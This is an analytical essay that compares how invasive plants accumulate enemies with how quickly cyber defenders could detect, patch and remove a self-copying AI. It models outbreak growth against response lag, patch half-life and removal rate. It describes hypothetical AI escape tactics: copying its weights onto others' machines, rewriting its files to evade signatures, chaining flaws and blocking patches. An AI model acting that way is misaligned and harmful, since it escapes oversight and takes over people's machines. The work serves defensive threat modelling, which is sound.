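# Cyber defenders' response delays compared with the spread of self-copying AI

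## Enemy accumulation in ecology and the question it raises about AI

Enemy accumulation is the process by which a species that people have brought to a new region gradually acquires new pathogens, parasites and predators. It follows enemy release, the advantage an introduced species gains by leaving its old enemies behind. Ecologists use the two ideas to explain why many invasions begin quickly and why some later fade. An introduced plant spreads at first with little to hold it back, but over the following decades more and more organisms infect it or eat it.

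Software can also spread by copying itself. A worm, for example, is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. An artificial intelligence (AI) system would spread in much the same way if it placed working copies of itself on other machines. Each copy would need either the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training and runs on) or access to a model already running somewhere. Such an AI might meet few defences suited to it at first and many more later, as security staff learned to recognise, block and delete it. The questions are whether this would happen soon enough, and whether it would reduce the number of copies or only slow their increase. Ecologists have asked both questions about plants, and their answers are less clear-cut than the idea of enemy accumulation suggests.

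### Japanese stiltgrass in the United States

Japanese stiltgrass (*Microstegium vimineum*) is an annual grass from Asia. According to *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations* (Goss, Kendig et al., 2020), it arrived in the United States by accident in the early 1900s but became widespread and abundant only from the late 1990s. It now grows in more than 25 states, in stands dense enough to suppress native trees and the plants beneath them. For nearly all the time since its arrival, botanists knew of no pathogen that infected it there and of few animals that ate it, and they attributed its success partly to enemy release.

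In 2009 the situation changed. Kleczewski and Flory (2010), in *Leaf Blight Disease on the Invasive Grass Microstegium vimineum*, described a disease new to science that spotted the leaves, wilted the plants and sometimes killed them. The cause was a fungus of the genus *Bipolaris*. Kendig, Svahnström and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging fungal pathogen of an invasive grass*, date the first American record of the grass to 1919, some ninety years earlier. Stricker, Harmon and colleagues (2014), in *Emerging pathogens in Microstegium-invaded plant communities*, sampled 81 populations across 18 states and found eight species of *Bipolaris* on stiltgrass, four of which also infected native grasses nearby. They could not tell whether the fungi had come from Asia with the grass or had spread to it from American plants.

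Ecologists call the full sequence boom and bust. *Introduction to the Special Issue*, which opens a collection of papers on soil microbes and plant invasions, describes the bust as the phase when an invader meets enemies it is poorly defended against, and its spread and impact decline. Stiltgrass has spread widely and gained enemies, but Goss and colleagues still list its suppression by disease as an open question. In long-term monitoring plots, populations of garlic mustard, another invader of woodland in eastern North America, were expanding at first but later shrank at most sites. Harmful changes in the soil around the plants are a possible cause.

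### Why enemies gather

Flory and Clay (2013), in *Pathogen accumulation and long-term dynamics of plant invasions*, write that an invasive plant may accumulate pathogens because it grows in dense stands, its range widens, pathogens from its native range arrive later, or local pathogens change in ways that let them infect it.

Density matters because many infections pass between neighbours. In the classic models of epidemics, a pathogen cannot establish itself until its host exceeds a threshold density. A rare newcomer is therefore safe partly because it is rare, and it loses that protection as it becomes common. According to *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management*, a review built around the invasive reed *Phragmites*, the chance that a virulent pathogen arises and causes a major die-off also increases as the invader grows more abundant. Genetic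 uniformity adds to the danger. Goss and colleagues give the example of the American corn crop of 1970. Seed companies had bred a labour-saving trait into their hybrids that also made the plants susceptible to a particular fungus, and the country lost 15% of its corn at a cost of $1 billion. Lower density does not always reduce disease, though. In one wheat experiment, wider spacing between rows led to more damage from a fungal disease, perhaps because the plants flowered more and stayed open to infection for longer.

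As a plant's range widens, it encounters more climates, habitats and resident species, each with its own pathogens. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, studied European plants that had gone wild in the United States. In their statistical model, the plants with the largest American ranges had 21 times as many pathogen species as those with the smallest.

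Trade carries a plant's old enemies to the places where it has been introduced. Goss and colleagues report that of 26 pathogens recorded on eucalyptus in South Africa, 23 came from abroad and only three had moved over from native trees. In *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens*, Sikes, Bufford and colleagues (2018) estimated how fast new fungal pathogens reached 131 crop, pasture, fruit and forestry species in New Zealand. The rate rose with imports from the 1880s until about 1980, then levelled off although imports kept growing. Arrivals fell for crops and pasture plants, where the country had invested most in quarantine and certified seed, but kept rising for forestry and fruit trees. Sikes and colleagues take this as evidence that targeted inspection works. It also means that the supply of enemies depends on trade and biosecurity as well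 as time.

Local pathogens can also switch hosts, sometimes quickly. Florida growers received the first southern highbush blueberry in 1984, and for about twenty years well-tended plantings had few disease problems. Then several hard-to-manage pathogens appeared that had never been recorded on the crop or its wild relatives. Genome sequences of one of them, a wilt bacterium, showed three distinct lineages native to the area, which suggests that local strains moved over from other plants. Pathogens seem to switch more easily to a crop with close relatives nearby, as blueberries have in Florida. Pines in South Africa have few close relatives there, and they had gathered only eight pathogens despite having been there longer than the eucalypts.

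Mitchell and colleagues attribute most of this to contact between host and pathogen. In their data, a plant's range, use in farming and time since arrival explained far more of how many pathogens it had gained in America than its height, leaf type and tolerance of poor soil, which explained little.

### How long accumulation takes

The best-known timescale for this accumulation comes from the same study. Mitchell and colleagues counted the rusts, smuts, powdery mildews and viruses recorded on each of 124 plant species in Europe and in the United States, and looked up when each plant had reached North America. Well-studied plants have longer lists of known diseases, so the researchers corrected for the number of publications on each host. In the fitted model, plants introduced 400 years ago carried six times as many pathogen species as plants introduced 40 years ago. The model assumes that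 the number of pathogen species grows by a constant percentage each year, so a sixfold rise over 360 years means growth of about 0.5% a year, or a doubling about every 140 years.

Even the longest-established plants still had 60% fewer pathogens in America than in Europe, and the curve showed no sign of flattening. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the lists of pathogens may take on the order of a thousand years to fill up. An older comparison, cited in the *Phragmites* review, found that trees introduced to Britain had as many fungal parasites as native British trees after 300 years. The two studies used different baselines, because Mitchell and colleagues compared each plant with its own species in Europe, while the older study compared introduced trees with native ones. Mitchell and colleagues also compared different species that had arrived at different times, rather than following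 a single plant for 400 years. Their results varied widely around the average, since nearly all recent arrivals had few pathogens, while old arrivals had either few or many.

In *Temporary enemy release*, Duncan, Sikes and colleagues (2014) estimated yearly rates from more than 13,000 New Zealand records of fungi on introduced plants. They modelled each fungus's arrival separately from its discovery, because more searching finds more fungi. Arrivals nationwide rose from about 3 species a year in 1900 to 20 in 2010. For 59 well-recorded host species, the average gain ranged from 0.05 fungi a year, or one every twenty years, to more than one a year. Sikes and colleagues put arrivals of new pathogens since 2000 at 5.9 a year across their 131 hosts. That is about one per host every 22 years, not counting fungi already in the country that spread to another host.

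Researchers have looked for accumulation in soil and leaves as well as in lists of species. *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species* (2010) examines how a plant affects its successors through the soil, where the organisms it fosters around its roots may help or harm the next generation. In New Zealand, the harm was greater for species that had been established longer and for those that had spread more widely. In *Differentiation of the Foliar Microbiomes From Co‐Occurring Grass Species*, Fulcher (2026) compared the microbes inside the leaves of stiltgrass and wavyleaf basketgrass growing in the same Maryland woods. Stiltgrass is the older invader, as botanists first detected wavyleaf basketgrass in North America in 1996. Its fungi were more diverse and varied less from leaf to leaf. With only two species, however, many differences besides time since arrival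 could explain the result, and many fungi that live inside leaves do no damage.

In the broadest synthesis, *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026) pooled 240 experiments on how far resident plants and their associated enemies reduce the performance of an alien plant. This resistance at first fell as the alien's time in the region lengthened, and rose again only after about 200 years. They suggest, and explored with a mathematical model, that invaders evolve and the weaker ones drop out before the native community has adapted. The early decline fits poorly with the idea that defences build up steadily from the start. Soil enemies also had no consistent effect on alien plants across the experiments, which fits poorly with both that idea and the soil results from New Zealand.

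### Evidence against a simple trend

Some well-designed studies find no link between time since introduction and enemies. Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, measured leaf damage on 16 plant species at five sites in their native Europe and seven in Australia, with 11,600 estimates in all. Plants in Europe had lost about 6.5 times as much leaf to herbivores as those in Australia, so enemy release was large. Yet it was no weaker in species that had been in Australia longer. The study is small for testing the effect of time, and most of its species had been in Australia for roughly 120 to 220 years, with no recent arrivals for comparison. The paper also cites an earlier meta-analysis, in which release was strongest in plants introduced less than 50 years before and had faded in those introduced 50 to 200 years before, and a survey of 35 species that found no effect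 of time.

A different objection comes from *Data from: No release for the wicked* (2016), the data record of a three-year experiment that grew 61 native, harmless exotic and invasive plant species together in common gardens. Damage increased with time since introduction and with range, as the accumulation idea predicts. But the invasive species suffered the most insect damage. If plants became invasive by escaping their enemies, these species should have suffered less than the others.

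Reports on stiltgrass conflict. Stricker and colleagues said in a 2014 talk that a population's age explained neither how common nor how severe the disease was, but that light and the number of plant species at a site were related to leaf damage. Goss and colleagues, several of whom worked on that survey, later described what appears to be its published version and named time since invasion as the main predictor of infection. The two statements may rest on different analyses or measures. Either way, the running example supports a steady build-up less strongly than a short summary would suggest.

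Despite these disagreements, introduced plants tend, on average, to gain enemy species over centuries. But the time since arrival does not predict well how quickly a particular plant gains enemies or how much damage they do, because both vary too much.

### Gaining enemies and being held back by them

A list of a host's enemies does not show how much they harm it. Mitchell and colleagues state that they counted pathogen species in a region and did not measure effects on the plants. A plant population shrinks only if each plant leaves, on average, less than one surviving descendant. A pathogen can cause spots on every leaf in a stand without bringing the average close to that level.

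Field experiments show that the fungi harm stiltgrass. *Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species* (2016) reports that the grass performed better where experimenters suppressed the fungi. Goss and colleagues add that plots treated with fungicide, at sites in Indiana and West Virginia, produced significantly more plant matter and seed. These experiments do not establish that stands of stiltgrass are getting smaller. In a greenhouse test, Kendig and colleagues sprayed the plants with one of the fungi and found no reduction in their mass at harvest 51 days later. This was a mild test, because few leaves became diseased (about 8% in the thinnest stands).

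Plants can absorb such losses in several ways. A tolerant plant grows new tissue and sets nearly as much seed as a healthy one, and dormant seeds in the soil replace a stand after a bad year. When disease thins a stand, the survivors may grow larger in the extra space. Populations also occur in scattered patches, and a pathogen does not reach all of them. Goss and colleagues conclude that there are few known examples of pathogens regulating invasive plants, although disease often limits crop yields. Their most striking case is Johnsongrass, which never escaped the pathogens of its native range and has been accumulating new ones, yet remains a noxious weed in the United States. Sheppard and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier synthesis of 52 studies, in which resident species rarely suppressed an invader completely.

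Accumulating enemies can even make an invasion worse. Flory and Clay describe spillback, in which pathogens build up on the invader and then infect the native plants around it. If the natives suffer more than the invader does, the invader gains a competitive advantage.

The clearest successes come from biological control, in which specialists import an enemy from the invader's homeland and release it. Xirocostas and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which such agents cut the mass and reproduction of weeds by more than 80%, but they note that attempts have also failed all over the world. Biological control may be the closer comparison for computer security, because defenders also choose their target and do not have to wait for a chance encounter.

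### From years to generations

Ecological delays of centuries can be compared with delays in software if both are measured against how fast the invader reproduces. The table converts the main intervals into generations. Stiltgrass is an annual, so each generation takes a year. The last column assumes a tree that first sets seed at age twenty.

| Interval | Years | Generations of an annual | Generations of the tree |
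|---|---|---|---|
| First US record of stiltgrass to first known disease | 90 | 90 | – |
| Sixfold rise in pathogen species (Mitchell and colleagues) | 360 | 360 | 18 |
| Resistance to alien plants starts to rise (Sheppard and colleagues) | about 200 | about 200 | about 10 |
| One more fungus on a slow-gaining host (Duncan and colleagues) | 20 | 20 | 1 |

A population that has filled its habitat keeps producing generations without growing, so generations can't be counted as doublings. But if stiltgrass had doubled only once every three years, it would have doubled thirty times in the ninety years before its first known disease, enough to turn one plant into about a billion. Its enemies arrived after most of the growth they might have prevented. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point more generally, that parasite species accumulate slowly compared with the population growth of many introduced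 hosts.

An AI would grow from one copy to about a million in twenty doublings. Human defenders' delay need not match the ninety generations of a grass, or any other figure from botany. Defenders may respond much faster relative to the AI's spread, and finding out requires measurements from computer security.

### The security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets an outsider make a machine do what its owner has not allowed. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw to gain access. Suppose a company's web server mishandles very long requests. The mishandling is the vulnerability, and a request written to take control of the server is the exploit. A worm carries one or more exploits, or steals or guesses passwords, and uses each machine it enters to attack the next.

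When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Security companies can also write a signature, a stored pattern that their software uses to recognise a known malicious file or behaviour. Staff or automatic tools can remove the intruder by shutting down its running copies and deleting its files.

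These defences act on different parts of the process, so they resemble a plant's enemies to different degrees. A patch closes a machine to one kind of attack, which is more like habitat loss than disease, and it does not affect copies that are already running. A signature is closer to a specialist pathogen because it can be very effective against the form it matches but useless against one that looks different. Only removal eliminates existing copies, as a predator does.

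### The argument in four premises

The analogy suggests an argument for expecting an outbreak of self-copying AI to be temporary. It needs four premises.

1. **Defences against a spreading AI begin to form.** Copies use computing power and network connections that belong to other people. Sooner or later somebody notices, works out what is happening and starts on a countermeasure.
2. **They add up.** A patch for one vulnerability stays in place while engineers write the next, and a signature stays in the database, so the obstacles that the AI faces become more numerous. This requires old defences to keep their value. If the AI alters its files so that signatures no longer match, or finds new vulnerabilities as fast as makers patch old ones, the list of defences lengthens without the pressure increasing.
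3. **They arrive within few enough doublings.** What counts is the whole wait from the first copy to a defence in use on most of the affected machines, divided by the time in which the number of copies doubles. The arithmetic of growth against delay determines how many doublings are too many.
4. **They reduce the population instead of only slowing it.** Defenders have to shut down copies faster than the remaining ones make new copies, and keep doing so. Halving the growth rate leaves a population that still grows.

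If all four hold, the number of copies rises, peaks and falls before the AI has spread too widely to remove.

Ecology supports some of the argument's premises much better than others. Studies of pathogens on introduced plants make it reasonable to expect that a large, spreading population will attract a growing number of enemies, at least on average. But plant enemies usually gathered long after the host had multiplied, and most of the evidence suggests that they do not greatly reduce its numbers. Weeds such as Johnsongrass carry many enemies and flourish, and the marked declines come mainly from deliberate biological control. A defender of the argument can reply that security staff also act deliberately, that they can send one signature to millions of machines, and that identical copies of an AI share their weaknesses, as the corn hybrids of 1970 did. A critic can answer that security staff,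 unlike fungi, may have to wait for a company to approve an update, and that an AI, unlike a plant, may be able to read a description of what is being used against it and rewrite itself. Both replies depend on facts about computers and the people who run them, so a test of the premises has to start from those facts.

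## How growth rate and response delay set the size of an outbreak

Three short formulas show how much an outbreak grows before defences take effect, and how fast defenders must remove copies to shrink it. They apply to any self-copying program. In the early 2000s, computer scientists derived similar versions of all three for worms.

A defence can be slow in two ways. A fixed lag is a wait before the defence takes effect everywhere at once. If a security company spends two days writing a signature and then sends it to every customer at once, the fixed lag is two days. A half-life is the time a gradual defence takes to protect half of the machines that are still vulnerable. If half of the vulnerable machines install a patch within three weeks, and half of the remainder within the next three, the half-life is three weeks. Many defences have both, because somebody has to write a patch before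 anybody can install it.

The formulas use four intervals:

- T, the doubling time, in which the number of copies doubles while nothing holds growth back
- L, the response lag, between the first copy and the start of the defence
- H, the patch-adoption half-life, in which half of the machines still vulnerable install the patch
- R, the removal half-life, in which defenders find and shut down half of the running copies

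For simplicity, the derivations assume that each copy picks its targets at random from the whole network (epidemiologists call this random mixing) and that all copies get in through the same flaw. They also assume that T, H and R stay constant throughout the outbreak and that patching is exponential, meaning the same fraction of the remaining vulnerable machines install the patch each day.

### Growth during the lag

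After one doubling time there are two copies for every original one, after two doubling times four, and so on. A lag of length L contains L/T doublings, so by the time the defence starts the population has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T).

If defenders take ten days to respond, an AI that starts as one copy and doubles every ten days will have two copies by then. One that doubles every day will have 1,024. One that doubles every six hours would reach about a trillion, so it would run out of machines well before the defenders responded.

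Because an outbreak grows exponentially during the lag, an unpredictable lag leads to larger outbreaks on average than a steady one of the same average length. Suppose the population doubles daily, and the lag is five days in half of all outbreaks and fifteen in the other half. The average lag is still ten days, but the average outbreak has about 16,400 copies when the defence starts, compared with about 1,000 if the lag is always ten days. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) derive an extreme case. In their model, each software flaw attracts a growing crowd of attackers until defenders discover and patch it, and both steps take a random time. The expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their effective patching rate, which is their patching capacity minus the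 rate at which new flaws appear. Otherwise, a few flaws with very long delays make the average infinite, even though each flaw attracts a finite number of attacks. A real network has a limited number of machines, so its average can't be infinite, but a few long delays could still make it very large. Cosandal and colleagues also strengthened attackers and defenders by the same factor, as AI might. In their example, patching sped up enough, but the defenders lost ground because discovery fell behind the attackers.

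### Reaction times in simulated worm outbreaks

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues produced the best-known estimates of how quickly defenders must respond to a worm. They simulated a worm modelled on Code-Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001. In the simulation, 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible internet addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. Those settings imply a doubling time of about 14 minutes. The reaction time included detecting an infection, alerting all the defenders and switching on the defence. They called a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

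One of the defences they tested was content filtering, in which machines or network equipment discard any traffic that contains the worm's signature. The worm spreads freely until the filters start and then stops at once, so the only delay is a fixed lag. Filtering was completely effective if it began within two hours, or just under nine doublings. To hold infections to 10%, the filters had to start within 18 minutes against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, and within two minutes against one that tried 1,000. Those limits are about thirteen and fourteen doublings. As the formula predicts, a faster worm leaves defenders less time but roughly as many doublings.

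These limits assume that filters protect every vulnerable machine and all start at the same time. Moore and colleagues then placed filters in only parts of a realistic map of the internet, and found that gaps in coverage limited the benefit of a fast response. When 75% of the networks that make up the internet had filters around their customers' networks and reacted after two hours, the Code-Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers worked better, keeping infections below 5%, because so much traffic crosses those providers' equipment. But even with filters at the top 100, which covered 99.7% of the paths, a worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines however quickly the filters reacted, because it spread through the remaining 0.3%.

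### Growth while machines install a patch

A patch takes effect gradually. If machines install it with half-life H, the share still vulnerable after a time t is 2^(−t/H). A copy that picks targets at random succeeds only when it hits a vulnerable machine, so its rate of success falls in the same proportion. The population grows by 1/T doublings a day when the patch comes out, half that after one half-life and a quarter after two. Adding up the growth over all the days to come gives

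(1/T) × ∫ 2^(−t/H) dt = H / (T × ln 2) ≈ 1.44 H/T doublings,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and ln 2 is about 0.693. Growth then stops, unless the copies have run out of vulnerable machines first. The copies already running stay where they are, because this calculation assumes that a patch keeps new copies out without curing infected machines.

When patching is exponential, a machine waits an average of 1.44 H for its patch. Gradual patching therefore allows as much growth as if every machine waited exactly that long and was then perfectly protected. The outbreak doubles (L + 1.44 H)/T times, where L is the lag before the patch comes out.

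This example uses H = 18.5 days, a figure from records of real patching, and L = 0, meaning the patch comes out on the day the first copy appears. With a doubling time of one day, the formula gives about 27 doublings, enough to turn one copy into 108 million. Few networks contain that many machines with the same flaw, so the copies would fill the network and patching would protect only the machines that installed the patch early. With a doubling time of ten days, the formula gives fewer than three doublings, or about six copies. The table adds two other doubling times and a slower patch.

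| Doubling time | Doublings, H = 18.5 days | Copies from one | Doublings, H = 100 days | Copies from one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26.7 | 108 million | 144 | more than any network could hold |
| 3 days | 8.9 | about 480 | 48 | more than any network could hold |
| 10 days | 2.7 | about 6 | 14 | about 22,000 |
| 30 days | 0.9 | about 2 | 4.8 | about 28 |

Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) reached a similar result through a more detailed analysis in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*. They found that the number of machines a worm finally infects grows approximately exponentially with the ratio of infection rate to patch rate. That ratio is H/T in the notation used here, and 1.44 H/T doublings multiply the number of copies by e^(H/T). Faster patching therefore shrinks an outbreak more than proportionally. If H halves, the growth factor falls to its square root, and the 108 million copies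 in the example become about 10,000. Releasing the patch one half-life before the outbreak starts has the same effect, because half of the machines are already safe by then.

The 100-day half-life in the table comes from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), in which Lohn and Jackson modelled the race between attackers and defenders after a flaw becomes public. They assumed that patches are installed at an exponential rate, with half of the machines protected after about 100 days and an average wait of 144 days. They fitted a different curve to the time it takes to write patches, with many arriving quickly and a few taking very long. To calculate the share of machines that attackers could break into, they multiplied the share still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists, which came from a third curve. The share open to attack peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5%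 after a year.

Lohn and Jackson then changed one stage at a time to see where better technology, including AI, would matter most. Writing patches instantly made little difference, because makers already have a patch ready for 78% of flaws when the flaws become public, and machines wait much longer for a patch to be installed than for it to become available. Writing exploits instantly made the danger much greater. Cutting the average installation delay to a fifth of its length helped more than writing patches faster, and it still greatly shortened exposure when exploits were available immediately. The formula for gradual patching also suggests that installation matters more, because H, which depends on installation, usually contributes more doublings than the wait for a patch.

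The 41% peak understates the exposure to a worm that is already spreading, because it averages over many flaws, including some for which nobody has written an exploit. A spreading worm already has an exploit, so every unpatched machine is vulnerable to it. At the patching pace that Lohn and Jackson assume, 68% of machines would still be unpatched after 55 days.

### Removing copies faster than they multiply

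Patching slows growth, but the population shrinks only if defenders also remove copies. Let s be the share of machines that are still vulnerable. Copying then adds s/T doublings a day, while removal takes away 1/R, since defenders halve the population every R days. Removal wins when 1/R is greater than s/T, which is the same as

R < T/s.

To shrink the population of AI copies when every machine is vulnerable, defenders must be able to halve it in less time than it takes to double. If only half the machines are vulnerable, they have up to twice that long. An average copy makes sR/T new ones before defenders shut it down, where s is the share of machines that are vulnerable, R is the time defenders take to halve the population, and T is the doubling time when every machine is vulnerable. The population shrinks when this number is below one, just as a plant population shrinks when each plant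 leaves fewer than one successor on average.

Moore and colleagues also tested a defence of this kind called address blacklisting, in which machines refuse all traffic from addresses that defenders know to be infected. A blacklisted copy keeps running but can no longer spread, so blacklisting limits the outbreak's growth as much as removing the copy would. To contain the Code-Red-like worm, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes of each infection, compared with two hours for filtering. Filtering needs only one signature for a worm, but blacklisting requires defenders to find every infected machine separately, and each machine took about 20 minutes to find its next victim. With a slower reaction, the worm would eventually have infected every vulnerable machine. In *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005) derived the general rule that blacklisting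 must take less time than a copy needs, on average, to infect one more machine. For Slammer, a much faster worm, that time was about ten seconds.

Moore and colleagues note that if the worm changes its code with every copy, defenders might need a separate signature for each infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than blacklisting. The stricter limit for blacklisting might therefore apply to an AI that can rewrite its own files.

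Some patches both cure an infected machine and protect it from reinfection. If infected machines install such a patch as readily as the others, R equals H. In the example with a one-day doubling time, the number of copies would then peak at about two million instead of 108 million and afterwards halve every 18.5 days. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant estimated that defenders had about seven hours before a worm like Code-Red reached a large part of its 360,000 potential victims. If a fixed set of servers handed out such a patch, the worm would peak at about 230,000 machines and take about 25 hours to clear. If each machine that received the patch passed it on to others, and the patch could spread twice as fast as the worm, infections would peak at about 1,800 and the outbreak would end in about five hours. If the two spread equally fast,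 the peak would be about 110,000. These results assume that the patch exists while infections are few and that an infected machine still accepts it, which a program in control of the machine might prevent.

### Machines that never receive the patch

Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, an analysis of how quickly firms fix known flaws, reports that they closed half within the first month but left 16% open for more than a year. By comparison, exponential patching with a half-life of a month would leave only about 0.02% of machines vulnerable after a year. Cyentia's figures count flaws rather than machines, but they are a reasonable basis for an example in which 16% of machines never install the patch.

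Such a tail changes both the patching formula and the condition for removal. Without removal, growth slows but continues until no vulnerable machines are left, with the doubling time levelling off at T/0.16, or 6.25 T. With removal, defenders can shrink the population only if they can halve it in less than 6.25 T, because T/s never rises above that. If the vulnerable share fell towards zero instead, T/s would rise without limit, and even slow removal would eventually shrink the population.

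Suppose the number of copies would double daily if unchecked, defenders remove half of the copies every five days, and a patch is available from the start. If half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch every 18.5 days, the outbreak peaks at about 7,000 copies after 43 days. If 16% of machines never install it and the rest do so at the same rate, the outbreak peaks at about 280,000 copies after 81 days. If defenders take seven days instead of five to remove half of the copies, the peak rises to about 45,000 when every machine is eventually patched. When 16% are never patched, the population keeps growing until it runs out of machines.

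Brumley and colleagues found the same kind of limit for defences that restrict the outgoing traffic of infected machines. Such a defence can slow a worm by at most a factor of two if half of all machines have it, and by at most a factor of ten if 90% do.

### How the assumptions affect the results

The exact shape of the patching curve matters less than its tail, the machines that stay unpatched longest. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, found that for most flaws it examined, the number of vulnerable systems fell in a roughly straight line and slowly levelled out. If the same number of machines install a patch each day until all are patched, and half are patched by time H, the outbreak goes through H/T doublings instead of 1.44 H/T. In the example with a one-day doubling time, that means 18.5 doublings instead of 27. The levelling-out counteracts this reduction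 because it leaves a tail of unpatched machines.

Random mixing is a fair approximation for a worm that picks addresses at random. Some worms target nearby addresses more often, and Moore and colleagues argue that a model can represent them with a higher contact rate, which here means a shorter T. Chance variation between outbreaks is harder to account for. After four hours, their simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but in the fastest 5% of runs it had infected more than 80%, because a few early copies found victims quickly. Defenders who plan for the average outbreak will therefore fail fairly often.

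T may also change as the population grows. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. When the agents work separately, a population of any size grows only if each agent adds new agents faster than existing ones are lost. This is the removal condition in another form. When the agents pool their work, larger groups succeed more often, so the population grows only above a critical size. In one illustration, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks, while a group of more than about 463 of the same agents grows. The paper presents this as a toy model and does not claim that real agents are near such a threshold. If the mechanism is right, removal fast enough to eliminate a small population could fail against a large one, which makes early removal more valuable.

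They also assume that each agent's chance of being lost stays the same as the population grows, but note that larger populations might be easier to detect. Enemy accumulation would have that effect. R would then fall as the population grew, and the outcome would depend on whether R fell faster than T.

The assumption of a single flaw favours the defenders most. If an AI switches to a new flaw each time machines have patched the last one, each new flaw allows another 1.44 H/T doublings, even if its patch comes out immediately. With H = 18.5 days and a doubling time T of ten days, one copy would grow to about six using one flaw, and to about 10,000 using five equally widespread flaws one after another.

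## The delay before malware is detected and removed

When defenders rely on a signature followed by a clean-up, the response lag L and the removal half-life R depend on a chain of events. A program infects its first machine, somebody obtains a sample (a copy of the file to examine), and a security company writes a signature and delivers it to customers' machines. Software or staff then find the copies already running and remove them. Most studies time only one or two of these steps, so two figures both called "detection time" may measure different delays.

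### From the first infection to the first sample

Much of the research relies on VirusTotal, an online service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus engines (the scanning parts of antivirus products) and shares the results with the security industry. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared a year of its reports, covering 235 million files, with records from tens of millions of Windows devices that used one large company's antivirus software. Among the 2.1 million new files that appeared in both datasets and were flagged by at least one engine, the median file was on a customer's device 4.4 hours before anyone sent it to VirusTotal. The mean gap was 21 days, because 12% of the files took at least three months to reach VirusTotal. However, 39% reached VirusTotal before they appeared on a customer's device.

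*The Detection Curveball* (Rowen, 2018) reports a similar median delay of seven hours between a Bromium customer opening a malicious file and the file's first scan elsewhere. Of the 100 files Rowen started with, 19 were still unknown outside Bromium after a month. Bromium had an interest in making detection look slow, because it sold software that isolates suspicious files instead of trying to recognise them. Its files had also already got past several other defences.

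Neither median covers malware that never reaches a shared service. The antivirus company in the larger study had flagged 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in VirusTotal's reports that year. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random million of these files and found that 89% had never been on VirusTotal. One company may therefore have a sample long before its competitors. According to *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016), large companies sometimes have samples more than 100 days before VirusTotal does.

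A fast-spreading program gives defenders many chances to collect a sample. Earlier work cited by van Liebergen and colleagues found that 94% of the files in antivirus records each appear on only one device. A worm that put the same file on thousands of machines would therefore stand out, but if it altered every copy, each copy would also appear on only one device, like most other files.

### How long a signature takes

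Once a company has a sample, it must decide whether the file is malicious and find a pattern, called a signature, that matches it without matching harmless software. Analysing one file by hand can take hours, and millions of new malicious files appear each month, according to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022). Companies therefore automate most of the work. Besides signatures, their engines use heuristics (rules of thumb, such as treating disguised code as suspicious) and machine-learning models trained on older malware. These methods can catch a new file before anyone has looked at it, so many files are detected without delay.

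*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) estimated that an average of about 48 days passed between the first sighting of a malicious file and the first McAfee update that detected it. The study checked 7,220 malicious files, collected over the year to November 2007, against an archive of McAfee's weekly signature updates. The average covers only the 5,147 files that those updates eventually detected. The other 29% still had no signature when the study ended, so the average for all the files would be longer. However, the weekly archive could not show responses made within hours, and antivirus companies now update far more often.

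In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) submitted fresh malware to VirusTotal every day for 30 days. To measure how long malware went undetected, they took the files that at least one engine detected at the end of the month and checked when detection began. On the day of collection, the engines together caught fewer than half of these files. In the worldwide set, they caught 55% within four days and about 65% by day 23. The share reached 100% on day 29, but it had to reach 100% by the end of the month because the researchers had excluded every file that was still undetected. The average engine's detection rate changed much less, by up to about ten percentage points over the month.

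That smaller change agrees with a later study from the University of Twente and MIT, *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024), which followed 1,500 recent files for 90 days. On the first day, an average of about 64% of engines flagged each file. The average rose to almost 69% over the first 30 days and then levelled off. These are shares of engines, not of files. The files came from MalwareBazaar, a site where security researchers share already identified malware, which may explain the high starting point. In a larger set of 635,000 files, detection varied widely between malware families (groups of programs with a common origin). About 72% of engines flagged a typical file from the Emotet family, but only 39% flagged one from Sload. For another family, Valyria, detection did not visibly improve with time.

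In the US Air Force thesis *Malware Detection and Signature Propagation*, Morath (2024) found a similar early jump. Detection reached about 60% within 24 hours, rose slowly to 74% on day 20 and then fell slightly.

Van Liebergen and colleagues separately studied the slow cases, 600,000 files that no engine flagged at first but at least four flagged later. The median delay was seven days and the mean was 23.8 days, though the delay was less than a day for 12% of the files. These files made up only 0.3% of all new uploads, which included many harmless files. The true share is probably higher, since VirusTotal had scanned most files only once.

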